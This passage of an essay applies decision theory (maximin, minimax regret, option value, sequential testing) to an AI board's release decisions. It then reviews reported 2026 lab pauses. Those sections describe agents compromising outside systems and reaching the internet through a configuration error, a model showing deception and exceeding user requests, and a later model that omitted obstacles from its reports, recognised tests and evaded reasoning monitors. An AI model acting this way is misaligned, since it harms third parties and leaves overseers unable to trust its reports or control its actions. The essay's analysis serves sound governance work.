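The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a milder form in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). The decision-maker keeps a set of possible probabilities, calculates each option's expected value under every one, and judges the option by the lowest result. In the running example, release counts as −$8bn, its value under the worried group's estimate, and refusal counts as 0, so the board refuses.

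Gilboa and Schmeidler were trying to explain how people treat unknown odds. In a well-known puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they expect fewer than 30 black balls. Yet they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they expect more than 30. No single estimate justifies both choices, but maximin does, because red and "black or yellow" are the bets with known chances.

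*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes disliking unknown odds from avoiding risk, which means giving more weight to bad outcomes. Once the experts agree on a figure, a director who only dislikes unknown odds should drop maximin, but one who wants to avoid risk would remain cautious and would do better to multiply the harm by a factor k.

Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that a decision-maker could take a weighted average of the best and worst cases. If the board gives the worst case a weight of α, release is worth (1 − α) × 1.8 − 8α, or 1.8 − 9.8α, so the board releases only if α is below 18.4%. The arithmetic is the same as for w, the probability the directors assign to the worried group being right, but α measures the directors' pessimism. New evidence should change w, but a board could reasonably use the same α for every dispute.

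The two also diverge when there are more than two estimates. If nine equally credible experts say 0.1% and one says 5%, an equal-weight average gives the 5% estimate a weight of w = 10%, and the board releases. A board that applies Hurwicz's rule with α = 20% refuses, because the rule uses only the highest and lowest estimates.

Under Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, a board chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded. In the running example, the maximum regret is $8bn for approving, the cost of a miss, and $1.8bn for refusing, the cost of a false alarm, so the board refuses.

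The table shows how high the worried group's estimate can go before each rule leads to refusal, if the calmer group stays at 0.1%.

| Rule | What the board compares | Decision | It would release if the worried group said less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | A worst case of −$8bn with 0 | Refuse | 1% |
| Minimax regret | A regret of $8bn with one of $1.8bn | Refuse | 1.9% |
| Hurwicz, α = 25% | −$0.65bn with 0 | Refuse | 3.7% |
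| Hurwicz, α = 10% | $0.82bn with 0 | Release | 9.1% |

Maximin and minimax regret can lead to different decisions when the release is worth more. If it brought $8bn instead of $2bn, its net value would be $7.8bn on the lower estimate of harm and −$2bn on the higher one. A board using maximin would still refuse because −$2bn is less than 0. A board using minimax regret would release, because refusing could cost it $7.8bn and releasing only $2bn. Maximin gives no weight to the benefit the board forgoes by refusing, which is a serious defect when hospitals or defenders need the model.

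Philosophers disagree over whether maximin or minimax regret is the cautious rule. In an example by Sven Ove Hansson, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lake is dying and adding iron acetate might save it. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water, though less than losing the lake would. It might also fail, so the worst case is a dead lake and harmed animals. Maximin favours leaving the lake alone, and minimax regret favours adding the chemical. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, while Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it takes account of forgone benefits.

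Minimax regret has its own drawback, since adding an option can change how the existing ones rank against each other. Allowing the board to wait adds an option, so it could change the ranking of the others.

### How one estimate can decide the matter

Suppose every expert puts the risk between 0.1% and 0.5%. Release is worth at least $1bn on all their estimates, so a board using maximin goes ahead. If one more expert estimates 5%, the worst case falls to −$8bn and the board refuses, however many experts still estimate 0.5% or less. With nine original experts, a board that averaged the estimates would still release, because the average of all ten would be at most 0.95%, just below break-even.

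An expert who wants to stop a release under maximin doesn't need to exaggerate much. An estimate above 1% is enough, whereas the expert would have to report about 10% if the board averaged ten estimates and the other nine were near zero.

The number of experts also matters, because adding one can raise the highest estimate but not lower it. Suppose each expert independently has a 5% chance of putting a safe model's risk above 1%. A board that consults ten experts will wrongly refuse 40% of safe models, as under the single veto, and a board that consults 30 will refuse 79%. A company can therefore make its rule more lenient by consulting fewer experts, without changing its written policy.

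Outsiders may raise an alarm out of self-interest. Sunstein accuses European farmers of invoking precaution to hold back American competitors who relied more on genetically modified crops. The head of a rival team inside a company, or a consultant who sells safety assessments, could use a maximin rule in the same way.

Hurwicz's rule is less vulnerable, mostly when the new estimate is low. If a new expert says 0.01%, the value of the best case rises only from $1.8bn to $1.98bn, because no release can be worth more than $2bn. The board would then release if α were below 19.8% instead of 18.4%. If a new expert says 10%, the worst case falls from −$8bn to −$18bn and the limit on α drops to 9.1%.

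### Which estimates count as credible

Under maximin, the argument shifts from probability to whose estimate to admit. The directors need a test for admitting estimates that does not depend on whether they like the result.

The causal-pathway test is a useful first step. David Resnik's version of the precautionary principle calls for reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. His criteria for plausibility include coherence, explanatory power, precedent and analogy, but he stresses that a plausible threat may still be extremely improbable. Plausibility is therefore a weak filter for maximin, because an estimate that barely passes can then determine the decision.

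Under a sharper, statistical test, the board can strike out an estimate if the evidence would be, say, 20 times more likely under a competing one. The 300 clean trials in the earlier testing example just meet that standard, so the board could drop the worried experts' estimate. But if those experts also think there is a 30% chance that the model recognises the test, the ratio is only about three and their estimate stays. They have to state this suspicion before the trials, since otherwise anyone could rescue a failed prediction by adding it later.

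The directors could instead set a minimum level of confidence. If they consider an estimate only when they think its holders have at least an 18.4% chance of being right, maximin always leads to the same decision as expected value in the two-group example. But they still have to judge w, and a lower minimum brings back refusals that the evidence doesn't justify. At w = 2%, for instance, release has an expected value of $1.6bn.

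Maximin works better when applied to the directors' own uncertainty about w. If their values range from 5% to 15%, release is worth at least 1.8 − 9.8 × 0.15 = $0.33bn, so they can approve it without agreeing on w. If the range reaches 25%, the worst value is −$0.65bn and they refuse. Gilboa and Schmeidler's method allows this because the set of probabilities need not consist of the experts' own estimates. The board remains cautious about its uncertainty, but one alarming estimate can no longer settle the decision unless a director gives it substantial weight.

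### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only under conditions he borrows from John Rawls. The decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities and must care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The options they reject must carry a realistic threat of unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner gives buying insurance as an everyday example.

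A release decision may meet some of these conditions and not others. A fifty-fold disagreement makes the probabilities unreliable, thousands of deaths are unacceptable, and a causal pathway can show that the threat is realistic. The condition about gains is harder to meet. A board could say it cares little about earning $2bn from a model that writes marketing copy, but it couldn't say the same about the benefits of a model that finds flaws in hospital software before attackers do. Refusing release also has to guarantee an acceptable result, which it doesn't if the company keeps using the model internally and the model can do damage there.

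Steel's objection is that these conditions make the decision easy, so several other rules give the same answer. The running example supports this. If the release were worth only $50m, the board would refuse under any of the rules discussed here, because even the calmer group's estimate would imply an expected loss of $150m. The conditions give little guidance on the hard cases, where refusal is expensive.

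*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle fits people's intuitions about central cases, and instead proposes a few precautionary practices from navigation systems. Even so, directors who want to use maximin could treat Gardiner's conditions as a checklist. The condition about gains is especially useful because, to apply it, they must admit how much they would give up.

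### When the precaution is dangerous too

Sunstein's main objection to the strong principle is that anyone who must avoid every possible risk to health has to reject inaction as well as action. His example is an American proposal to cut the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The existing limit might have been causing more than 100 deaths a year, or as few as six. The stricter one would cost over $200m a year, and some economists estimate that one person dies for every $7m to $50m spent on regulation, because it makes people poorer and poorer people are less healthy. On those figures, the stricter limit might itself cause between 4 and about 30 deaths a year. People might also switch to private wells with more arsenic in them.

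A common reply is that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. The running example supports this reply. If one life is lost for every $7m to $50m forgone, forgoing $1.8bn would lead to between 36 and about 260 deaths. That would be a grave loss, but well short of the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so a board whose rule covers only severe harm would not have to reject refusal on that ground. Sunstein concedes that people could sensibly rewrite the principle to give unlikely catastrophes careful attention, as long as they weighed the risks on every side.

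His objection is harder to answer when refusal might also contribute to severe harm. Suppose a credible expert thinks there is a 1.5% chance that withholding the model leaves defenders unable to stop an attack of that size. A board that must reject any option with a credible risk of 1% or more must then reject both release, at 5%, and refusal, at 1.5%. As Steel points out, requiring a minimum level of evidence does not solve this, because the precaution's own dangers may meet the requirement.

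Steel's solution is proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome of the precautions that meet this requirement. He recommends that decision-makers set a safety target and then use the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice. In the example, a threshold just above 1.5% would work, since the board could then reject release without also rejecting refusal.

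If the expert put the danger of withholding the model at 6%, any threshold that ruled out release would also rule out refusal. The board couldn't justify refusal on precautionary grounds and would need another measure, such as giving the model to defenders first. The main merit of Steel's procedure is that it makes directors look for the dangers of both release and refusal. Its weakness is that someone who sets the threshold after hearing the estimates can steer the result.

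In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) identifies a problem for rules that allow some trade-off between catastrophic risk and ordinary benefits. Such rules need to exempt small risks, because otherwise any increase in the risk of catastrophe would outweigh any benefit. But he proves that, under some technical conditions, both of the obvious exemptions cause problems.

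One exemption lets a board ignore small differences in risk. Suppose the board disregards any increase below 0.1 percentage points, and the company proposes 98 updates that each add 0.05 points of risk and $10m of benefit. The board approves every update because it prefers each version to the one before it, and the risk rises from 0.1% to 5%. It would have rejected that change if the company had proposed it all at once, because it prefers the first version to the last.

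The other exemption ignores risks below a fixed level. Like any probability floor, it lets small risks pass one by one, however large their total. Stefánsson concludes that someone using such a rule would have to evaluate all policies or products together, which he thinks is not feasible. Defenders of precaution can respond that consistency across every set of choices is too much to demand. An easier remedy for a board is to compare each update with the last version it examined in full, and to keep a running total of the risk it has accepted.

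### How often precautions prove unnecessary

For a 2013 European Environment Agency report on early warnings, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics of precaution had listed as false alarms. They concluded that regulators had acted against a risk that turned out not to exist in only four cases. These were the American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. Most of the others involved real risks, open scientific questions or alarms that had never led to regulation. A false alarm can take a long time to correct. Congress required warning labels on saccharin in 1977, after studies found cancer in rats, and did not repeal the requirement until 2000, after scientists had found that the mechanism behind the rat cancers did not apply to humans.

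Four false alarms out of 88 cases is a poor guide to how often precautions are mistaken, because the 88 were cases that critics had complained about. The rate of false alarms depends on how many precautions governments took altogether. A strict precaution also prevents the experience that might show it was unnecessary.

The review is good evidence that critics have exaggerated their list, but a board can't use it to estimate how many false alarms to expect. A high rate of false alarms also doesn't necessarily mean that a rule is bad. With a break-even weight of 18.4%, the board in the running example should accept up to about 4.4 false alarms for every dangerous model it stops.

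The swine flu programme of 1976 is the most instructive of the four. Early that year a new strain infected up to 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Officials thought it resembled the 1918 pandemic virus, and the health secretary, David Mathews, cited projections that it would kill a million Americans that year. In March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135m to vaccinate the whole population. Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people, but the virus never spread beyond the base.

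In December the government suspended the vaccination programme because some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is sometimes fatal. Investigators found 532 cases among recently vaccinated people and estimated the extra risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations. About 30 of these patients died.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who examined the 1976 swine flu vaccination decision for the government in 1978, reported that the scientific advisers' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ranged from 2% to 20%. Nobody had asked the scientists for these estimates, so the worst case reached the president's advisers without a probability and sounded like a forecast.

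The harm that followed does not show that preparing was a mistake. A 2% chance of a million deaths is an expected 20,000 deaths, so a vaccine that prevented even a tenth of them would have prevented far more deaths in expectation than the programme caused. The better criticism is that the response was disproportionate. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, came to favour making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, which would have given much of the same protection and spared people the injections when no outbreak came. The officials had treated vaccination as the cautious choice and paid too little attention to what it might do to healthy people.

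### Demanding evidence before acting

A similar dispute has arisen over AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks accumulates slowly. Policymakers may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Evidence is slow to accumulate partly because companies keep much of what they know private. Testing before release has also become less reliable, since models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

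Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations and do not judge which error is worse. They report that several developers added safeguards in 2025, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, because they couldn't rule out that a new model would help novices build weapons. They also found no established way for anyone to check, before release, a developer's decision to accept a risk, which leaves that job largely to the developer's own board.

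Some researchers and politicians want strong evidence before governments impose heavy restrictions. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that evidence of risk should meet a high standard if policymakers pursue policies that are hard to reverse. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) adds that evidence is far from certain to inform policy without deliberate effort. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and call estimates of the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI meaningless, because no past data exist to calibrate them. If they are right, a board can't solve the problem by choosing the highest estimate, since applying maximin to experts' figures only makes sense if the figures are meaningful. The directors would have to rely on arguments about causal pathways and on how much each precaution costs.

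Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and there is no record of disasters that have never happened before. Much of the research also comes from the companies that regulation would affect. The paper compares recent statements about AI with 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco and a 1990 paper against action on climate change, all of which ask for more evidence first. The resemblance is a reason to check who is asking and why, but it doesn't show that the request is wrong, since people who asked for more evidence about saccharin were right.

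Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about how they go about it. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone the first kind, such as a ban on a particular use. But they think it is a reason to adopt the second kind at once, because registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence and cost little. Opponents worry that such requirements would lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded people that heavier regulation was necessary.

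They write about government regulation, but a board can make the same distinction. If the directors give a worried expert only a 5% chance of being right, refusing the release would give up an expected $1.31bn. An outside assessment at $10m would cost less than a hundredth of that, so the expert's doubt can easily justify more scrutiny even if it is too weak to justify refusal.

A board that acts only on documented danger may find that nobody has documented any. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about employees who describe a product's hazards in writing, since an opposing lawyer may later use the document in court. Directors could counter this by requiring every reviewer to record a risk estimate and the reasons for it, whether or not the reviewer objects to the release.

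## Delay as an option

A board can release a model, refuse to release it, or postpone the decision. Waiting costs money, so it makes sense only if the directors might learn something that changes their choice, or if staff can make the model safer in the meantime.

### Why waiting can be worth paying for

Economists developed the theory in the 1970s for projects such as building on unspoiled land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher pointed out that an owner who leaves land alone this year can still develop it next year, but can't undo the development once it is done. If the owner will know more by next year, waiting has an extra value, called option value, even if the owner doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry showed in the same year that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose irreversible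 projects too often.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with both equally likely, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory now is worth $600, but waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773. A firm that builds now because the project looks profitable gives up $173 in expected value.

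A firm that waits to build a factory gains only if the price of its product falls, because a firm that has already built benefits from a rise anyway. Ben Bernanke called this the bad news principle in 1983. A board inclined to release a model should likewise ask what bad news it might hear, how likely that news is, and how much it would save by hearing it before the launch.

The theory fits a release decision imperfectly. Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information arrives while the land stays as it is. Some facts about a model, such as which criminals will try to use it and how hard, may emerge only after release, so a board might not learn them by waiting.

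### What a test is worth

Suppose the board in the running example can delay the release and run a test, at a total cost of $0.3bn whatever the result. If the test is perfect, the board releases the model when the calmer group is right and earns 1.8 − 0.3 = $1.5bn. When the worried group is right, the board withholds the model and loses the $0.3bn. The expected value of waiting is 1.5 − 1.8w, where w is the board's weight on the worried group.

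Waiting is better than immediate release if the expected loss it avoids, 8w, exceeds 0.3, so w must be above 3.75%. It is better than refusal if 1.5 − 1.8w is positive, so w must be below about 83%. The board should wait at weights between those limits, even though without a test it would release the model at some of them and refuse it at others. A perfect test is worth most, $1.47bn, at the break-even weight of 18.4%.

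With an imperfect test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 1.8 × (1 − w) − 0.2 × 8 × w − 0.3, or 1.32 − 3.22w. Waiting is the best choice only when w is between 7.3% and 41%.

| Expected value in $bn | w = 5% | w = 10% | w = 20% | w = 30% | w = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1.31 | 0.82 | −0.16 | −1.14 | −3.10 |
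| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 1.41 | 1.32 | 1.14 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Wait for the imperfect test | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.35 | −0.29 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 1.01 | 0.52 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

At w = 50%, the board should refuse to release the model instead of paying for the imperfect test. A clean result would lower w to 18.2%, barely below break-even, so the directors would release the model but expect to gain almost nothing from it. The test would be worth about $10m to them and cost $300m. This goes against the common instinct to ask for more tests when opinion is evenly split. An even split is far above the break-even weight here, and only a very good test could lower w enough to make release worthwhile.

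The bottom row of the table shows a delay that brings no information. Such a delay is always $0.3bn worse than the better of release and refusal. Directors who postpone a decision because the meeting has been difficult incur this loss.

The option to delay can also change the decision under a precautionary rule. Without a test, a board using minimax regret refuses the release, which limits its largest regret to $1.8bn. If it can delay for a perfect test, its regret is $0.3bn whichever group is right, so it waits. With the imperfect test, its regret is $1.9bn if the worried group is right, slightly more than the regret of refusing, so it refuses. A board using maximin never pays for a test, because refusal guarantees 0 and any test might lose money.

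A delay can also improve the model. Suppose the same $0.3bn buys better safeguards that halve the probability of severe harm on both groups' estimates, to 0.05% and 2.5%. Release is then worth $1.6bn or −$3.3bn after the cost of the delay. Repairing the model and then releasing it is best if w is between about 4% and 33%, even if the directors never find out which group was right. They should therefore ask whether the staff who want more time intend to study the model or to change it. If the staff intend to change it, evidence that the safeguards work would be far more useful to the directors than a clean test at the end.

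### Conditions for a sound delay

A delay is sound only if it is meant to answer a specific question. "Is the model safe?" is too broad, because no result would settle it. "Do attackers get past the safeguards in more than a tenth of serious attempts?" is narrow enough to answer, and each group of experts can say in advance what answer it expects.

Delay also needs a test whose result could move w across the break-even weight. A board that starts at w = 30% and runs the imperfect test will move to about 77% after a flag and 9% after a clean result, so the test can change its decision. The directors can check this before spending anything by asking each group how likely each possible result would be if that group were right. If both groups give the same probabilities, the test can't separate them. The test may be less useful for a model that can tell when it is being tested. If a dangerous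 model has a 30% chance of recognising the test and behaving well throughout, the test catches 56% of dangerous models instead of 80%, and waiting is the best choice only for w between about 10% and 26%.

A board that delays its decision needs a deadline, because waiting does more harm the longer it lasts, and a default in case the test result is unclear. In a company that controls its own testing, the better default is to refuse release, for the same reason that the burden of proof belongs with the release team. Objectors could then gain by disputing the test method until the deadline passes, so the board should be willing to reopen the question if someone proposes a better test.

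OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts during training meets all these conditions on a very small scale. A product launch needs weeks instead of minutes, but the directors could write the instruction in the same form.

### Wald's stopping rule

A board that has a good test must still decide how much testing is enough. The statistician Abraham Wald worked on this problem during the Second World War, when the American military wanted to inspect ammunition without wasting too much of it. The usual method was to choose the number of trials in advance and check the results at the end. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), Wald showed how to check the results after every trial and stop once the evidence was strong enough.

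The tester keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the worried group is right, divided by their probability if the calmer group is right. α is the share of safe models the tester is willing to flag wrongly, and β is the share of dangerous models he is willing to miss. He calls the model dangerous when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, calls it safe when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise runs another trial. With the imperfect test's error rates, α = 10% and β = 20%, the limits are 8 and 0.22.

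The two groups in the example put the chance that the safeguards fail against a serious attack at 20% and 5%. Suppose testers run realistic attack campaigns one after another, and whichever group is right about this figure is also right about the model as a whole. Each successful attack multiplies the ratio by 20/5 = 4, and each failed one multiplies it by 80/95, or about 0.84. Nine failed attacks in a row would be enough to clear the model, and two successes within the first six campaigns would be enough to condemn it. If exactly one attack succeeded, the testers would need 17 failures in total to clear the model.

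This procedure needs 12 to 14 campaigns on average. A test with a fixed number of campaigns would need 21 to keep both error rates within the same limits. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average. When each campaign takes several days, using this procedure could shorten a delay by weeks.

The main danger is checking the results as they arrive without fixing the limits first. A release team that can repeat the imperfect test until the model passes will get a dangerous model through within five attempts 67% of the time. Wald's rule prevents this because every result stays in the ratio.

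The test can also run for a long time if the true figure lies between the two groups' figures, so it still needs a deadline. For a board that began at w = 20%, the limits mean stopping when w reaches about 67% or falls to about 5%. If time runs out first, the directors can compare the current w with 18.4%, or apply the default they chose at the start.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 was a delay partly for information and partly for repairs. After its agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, the company stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each task to decide which could resume. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models intended for release. Fortune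 (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

The longer hold on OpenAI's largest planned run is closer to what Arrow and Fisher had in mind. OpenAI did smaller training runs and evaluations first, so it could see how the models behaved, check the safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment before starting the largest run. It also moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems ahead of other research, which made sense because the decision to resume depended partly on that work.

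OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, saying that new safety and security requirements were in place and that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Its August 18 announcement had described the kind of evidence it wanted but gave no date or measurable standard for "more evidence of alignment". Outsiders can see that OpenAI tightened its controls but can't check whether the evidence of alignment was as strong as the company had hoped.

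Anthropic also paused work, though this became public later. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause. Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, along with some cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models.

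OpenAI's controls did not prevent a second pause. In late September the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer, and announced that it had paused training of its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quoted its promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also expected to have to pause again as AI developed. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributes the pause to a research model that exploited a configuration error in September to get limited access to the internet.

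The length of this pause is uncertain. Condon dates the decision to September 25. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1 after 11 days, which would mean it stopped around September 20. OpenAI announced the resumption only on October 23. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the company had by then tightened its security controls and barred internet access during training of its most advanced models.

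"Confident" is a weak condition for ending a delay, because only the company can tell whether it has been met. But the pause did end with a specific change that addressed a specific failure. The company could have set a stronger condition by naming that change at the start, for example by committing to resume once the training systems had no route to the internet and an outside team had failed to find one.

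### The model that OpenAI held back

On September 28, while training was paused, OpenAI confirmed that it would not go ahead with its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reports differ on whether this was a delay or a refusal. AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) describes a delay prompted by concerns from the company's own researchers. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, writes that OpenAI would not release the model and cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had scrapped the launch.

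The reports largely agree on the reasons. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing its tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. It also showed what the company considered high levels of deception, and would go beyond a user's request without checking back.

GPT-6.1 Astra resembles the running example less than GPT-6 Astra did in August. OpenAI had already tested GPT-6.1 Astra and didn't like the results, so waiting longer would have helped mainly by giving it time to change the model. OpenAI did not apply the decision to the whole 6.1 generation. On October 26 it published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra, with sections on whether that model respected warnings and avoided deceiving users.

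GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, seven weeks after the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the new model's predecessor, which suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra was never released to the public. OpenAI had changed its training controls in the meantime. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet, and reports that OpenAI adjusted the new models' refusals after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well.

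It is harder to tell how much the behaviour that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra had improved. According to Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's safety overview, the new models performed about as well on most alignment evaluations as GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model to go on sale, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". So OpenAI withheld one model partly for deceptive behaviour, then released another that did worse than GPT-6 Astra on a related measure. The two decisions could still be consistent if GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse, and its scores would show whether it was.

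A board that delays for a month to test a model like GPT-6.2 Astra should also expect to learn less than it would have a year earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing that testers were evaluating it, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz suspects that similar scores from a more test-aware model mean that alignment has got worse. That may be too pessimistic, since the scores alone can't show it.

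The announcements and reports don't disclose any role for the board. OpenAI's posts of August 18 and September 1 describe the pauses and the delay to Astra without mentioning the directors or their Safety and Security Committee, and AP attributes the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra to researchers. The committee may have reviewed all of these decisions in private, as its powers allow, but if it did, other boards can't learn from the public record how it handled them.

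Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that it was "seemingly unilateral", and argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Involving the board would only partly address this objection, because directors are part of the company too, but people who had not built the model would at least consider the decision.

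### What a delay costs

The most obvious cost of delay is lost use. If the $2bn benefit in the running example arrives evenly over the 12 months before a successor replaces the model, each month of delay costs $167m. The $0.3bn would then cover a $50m test and six weeks of waiting. Each extra month adds about two percentage points to the lowest weight at which even a perfect test is worthwhile.

Delay does less harm when customers have a good substitute. People who wanted a better Astra waited between two and seven weeks longer than OpenAI had planned, but could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. According to Rojas, GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Patients who faced the drug lag often had no such substitute. A company whose rivals do not wait may also lose customers permanently.

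Delay can do more than inconvenience defenders. Even when GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI expected the model's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended. If a delay leaves a 0.1% chance of a $200bn attack that defenders could have prevented with the model, its expected cost rises by $0.2bn. The lowest weight at which it is worth waiting for a perfect test then rises from 3.75% to 6.25%.

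The model can do harm inside the company while the public waits for it, as OpenAI's own agents had done. The company's September pause covered internal use of its most advanced systems as well as training. Postponing only the release leaves the internal risk in place. It also makes waiting cheaper for the company, which can keep using the model for its own research. Directors should ask which internal uses will continue during a delay, and count the chance that they lead to severe harm as part of the delay's cost. A 0.1% chance adds $0.2bn here too.

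Repeated delays can also turn into a refusal that nobody decided on. The cost of each extension looks small compared with a possible disaster, and the staff who understand the model move on to the next one. Six delays at $0.3bn each would use up the $1.8bn that a safe model was worth. Money already spent shouldn't influence the next decision, so each extension needs its own question and its own test. A board that can't name a question and test should refuse the release openly and record its reasons. The conflicting reports about GPT-6.1 Astra illustrate the problem, since nobody outside the company could tell whether to expect the model.

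### A moratorium that ended

Biologists have shown that a delay can end on schedule. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, and some worried that this work might create a new infectious disease or spread cancer. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily postpone certain experiments, including giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from animal viruses into them. The pause would last until researchers understood the hazards better or found adequate ways to keep the organisms from spreading. The letter also called for an international meeting early the following year.

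About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, seven months after the letter appeared. They had little new evidence about the danger. They ended the general moratorium mainly by agreeing on safeguards, which were stricter for experiments with a higher estimated risk. Researchers doing the riskier work would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The participants still ruled out a few of the most dangerous experiments.

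In June 1976 the American National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded, so in practice some laboratories waited much longer than seven months. The agency relaxed the rules from the late 1970s as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were far less dangerous than people had feared. This evidence came largely from work that the safeguards had allowed. If the biologists had insisted on settling the danger question before resuming, they might have waited for years, because they needed the experiments to answer it.

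Some participants thought even this delay was too long. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later decided the restrictions were unnecessary. Others complained that scientists had judged the risks of their own work and left weapons and ethics off the agenda. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own pause on some of the research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A panel of residents with no expertise in the field heard from both sides for several months, and in early 1977 the city let the work proceed with extra precautions.

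The biologists had some advantages that an AI company's directors lack. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public funds, and the bacteria did not behave differently when observed. The directors can still copy the letter's two conditions for ending the delay. If a test fails to settle the experts' dispute by the deadline, better safeguards may make release acceptable on either group's estimate. In the running example, the safeguards would have to cut the worried group's estimate from 5% to below 1%.

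## Limited release as a middle course

If safeguards can't yet bring the worried group's estimate below 1%, a company can also release the model only to selected users or withhold some of its functions. This keeps part of the benefit, removes part of the risk and lets the company watch how people use the model before expanding the release.

Suppose a limited release in the running example keeps 40% of the benefit, or $0.8bn, and 10% of the risk. If p is the probability of severe harm from a full release, the limited release has an expected value of 0.8 − 20p billion dollars, so the break-even value of p rises from 1% to 4%. That expected value is $0.78bn (0.8 − 0.02) if the calmer group is right and −$0.2bn (0.8 − 1) if the worried group is right. Compared with a full release, the board gives up $1.02bn in expected value if the calmer group is right, but its expected loss if the worried group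 is right falls from $8bn to $0.2bn.

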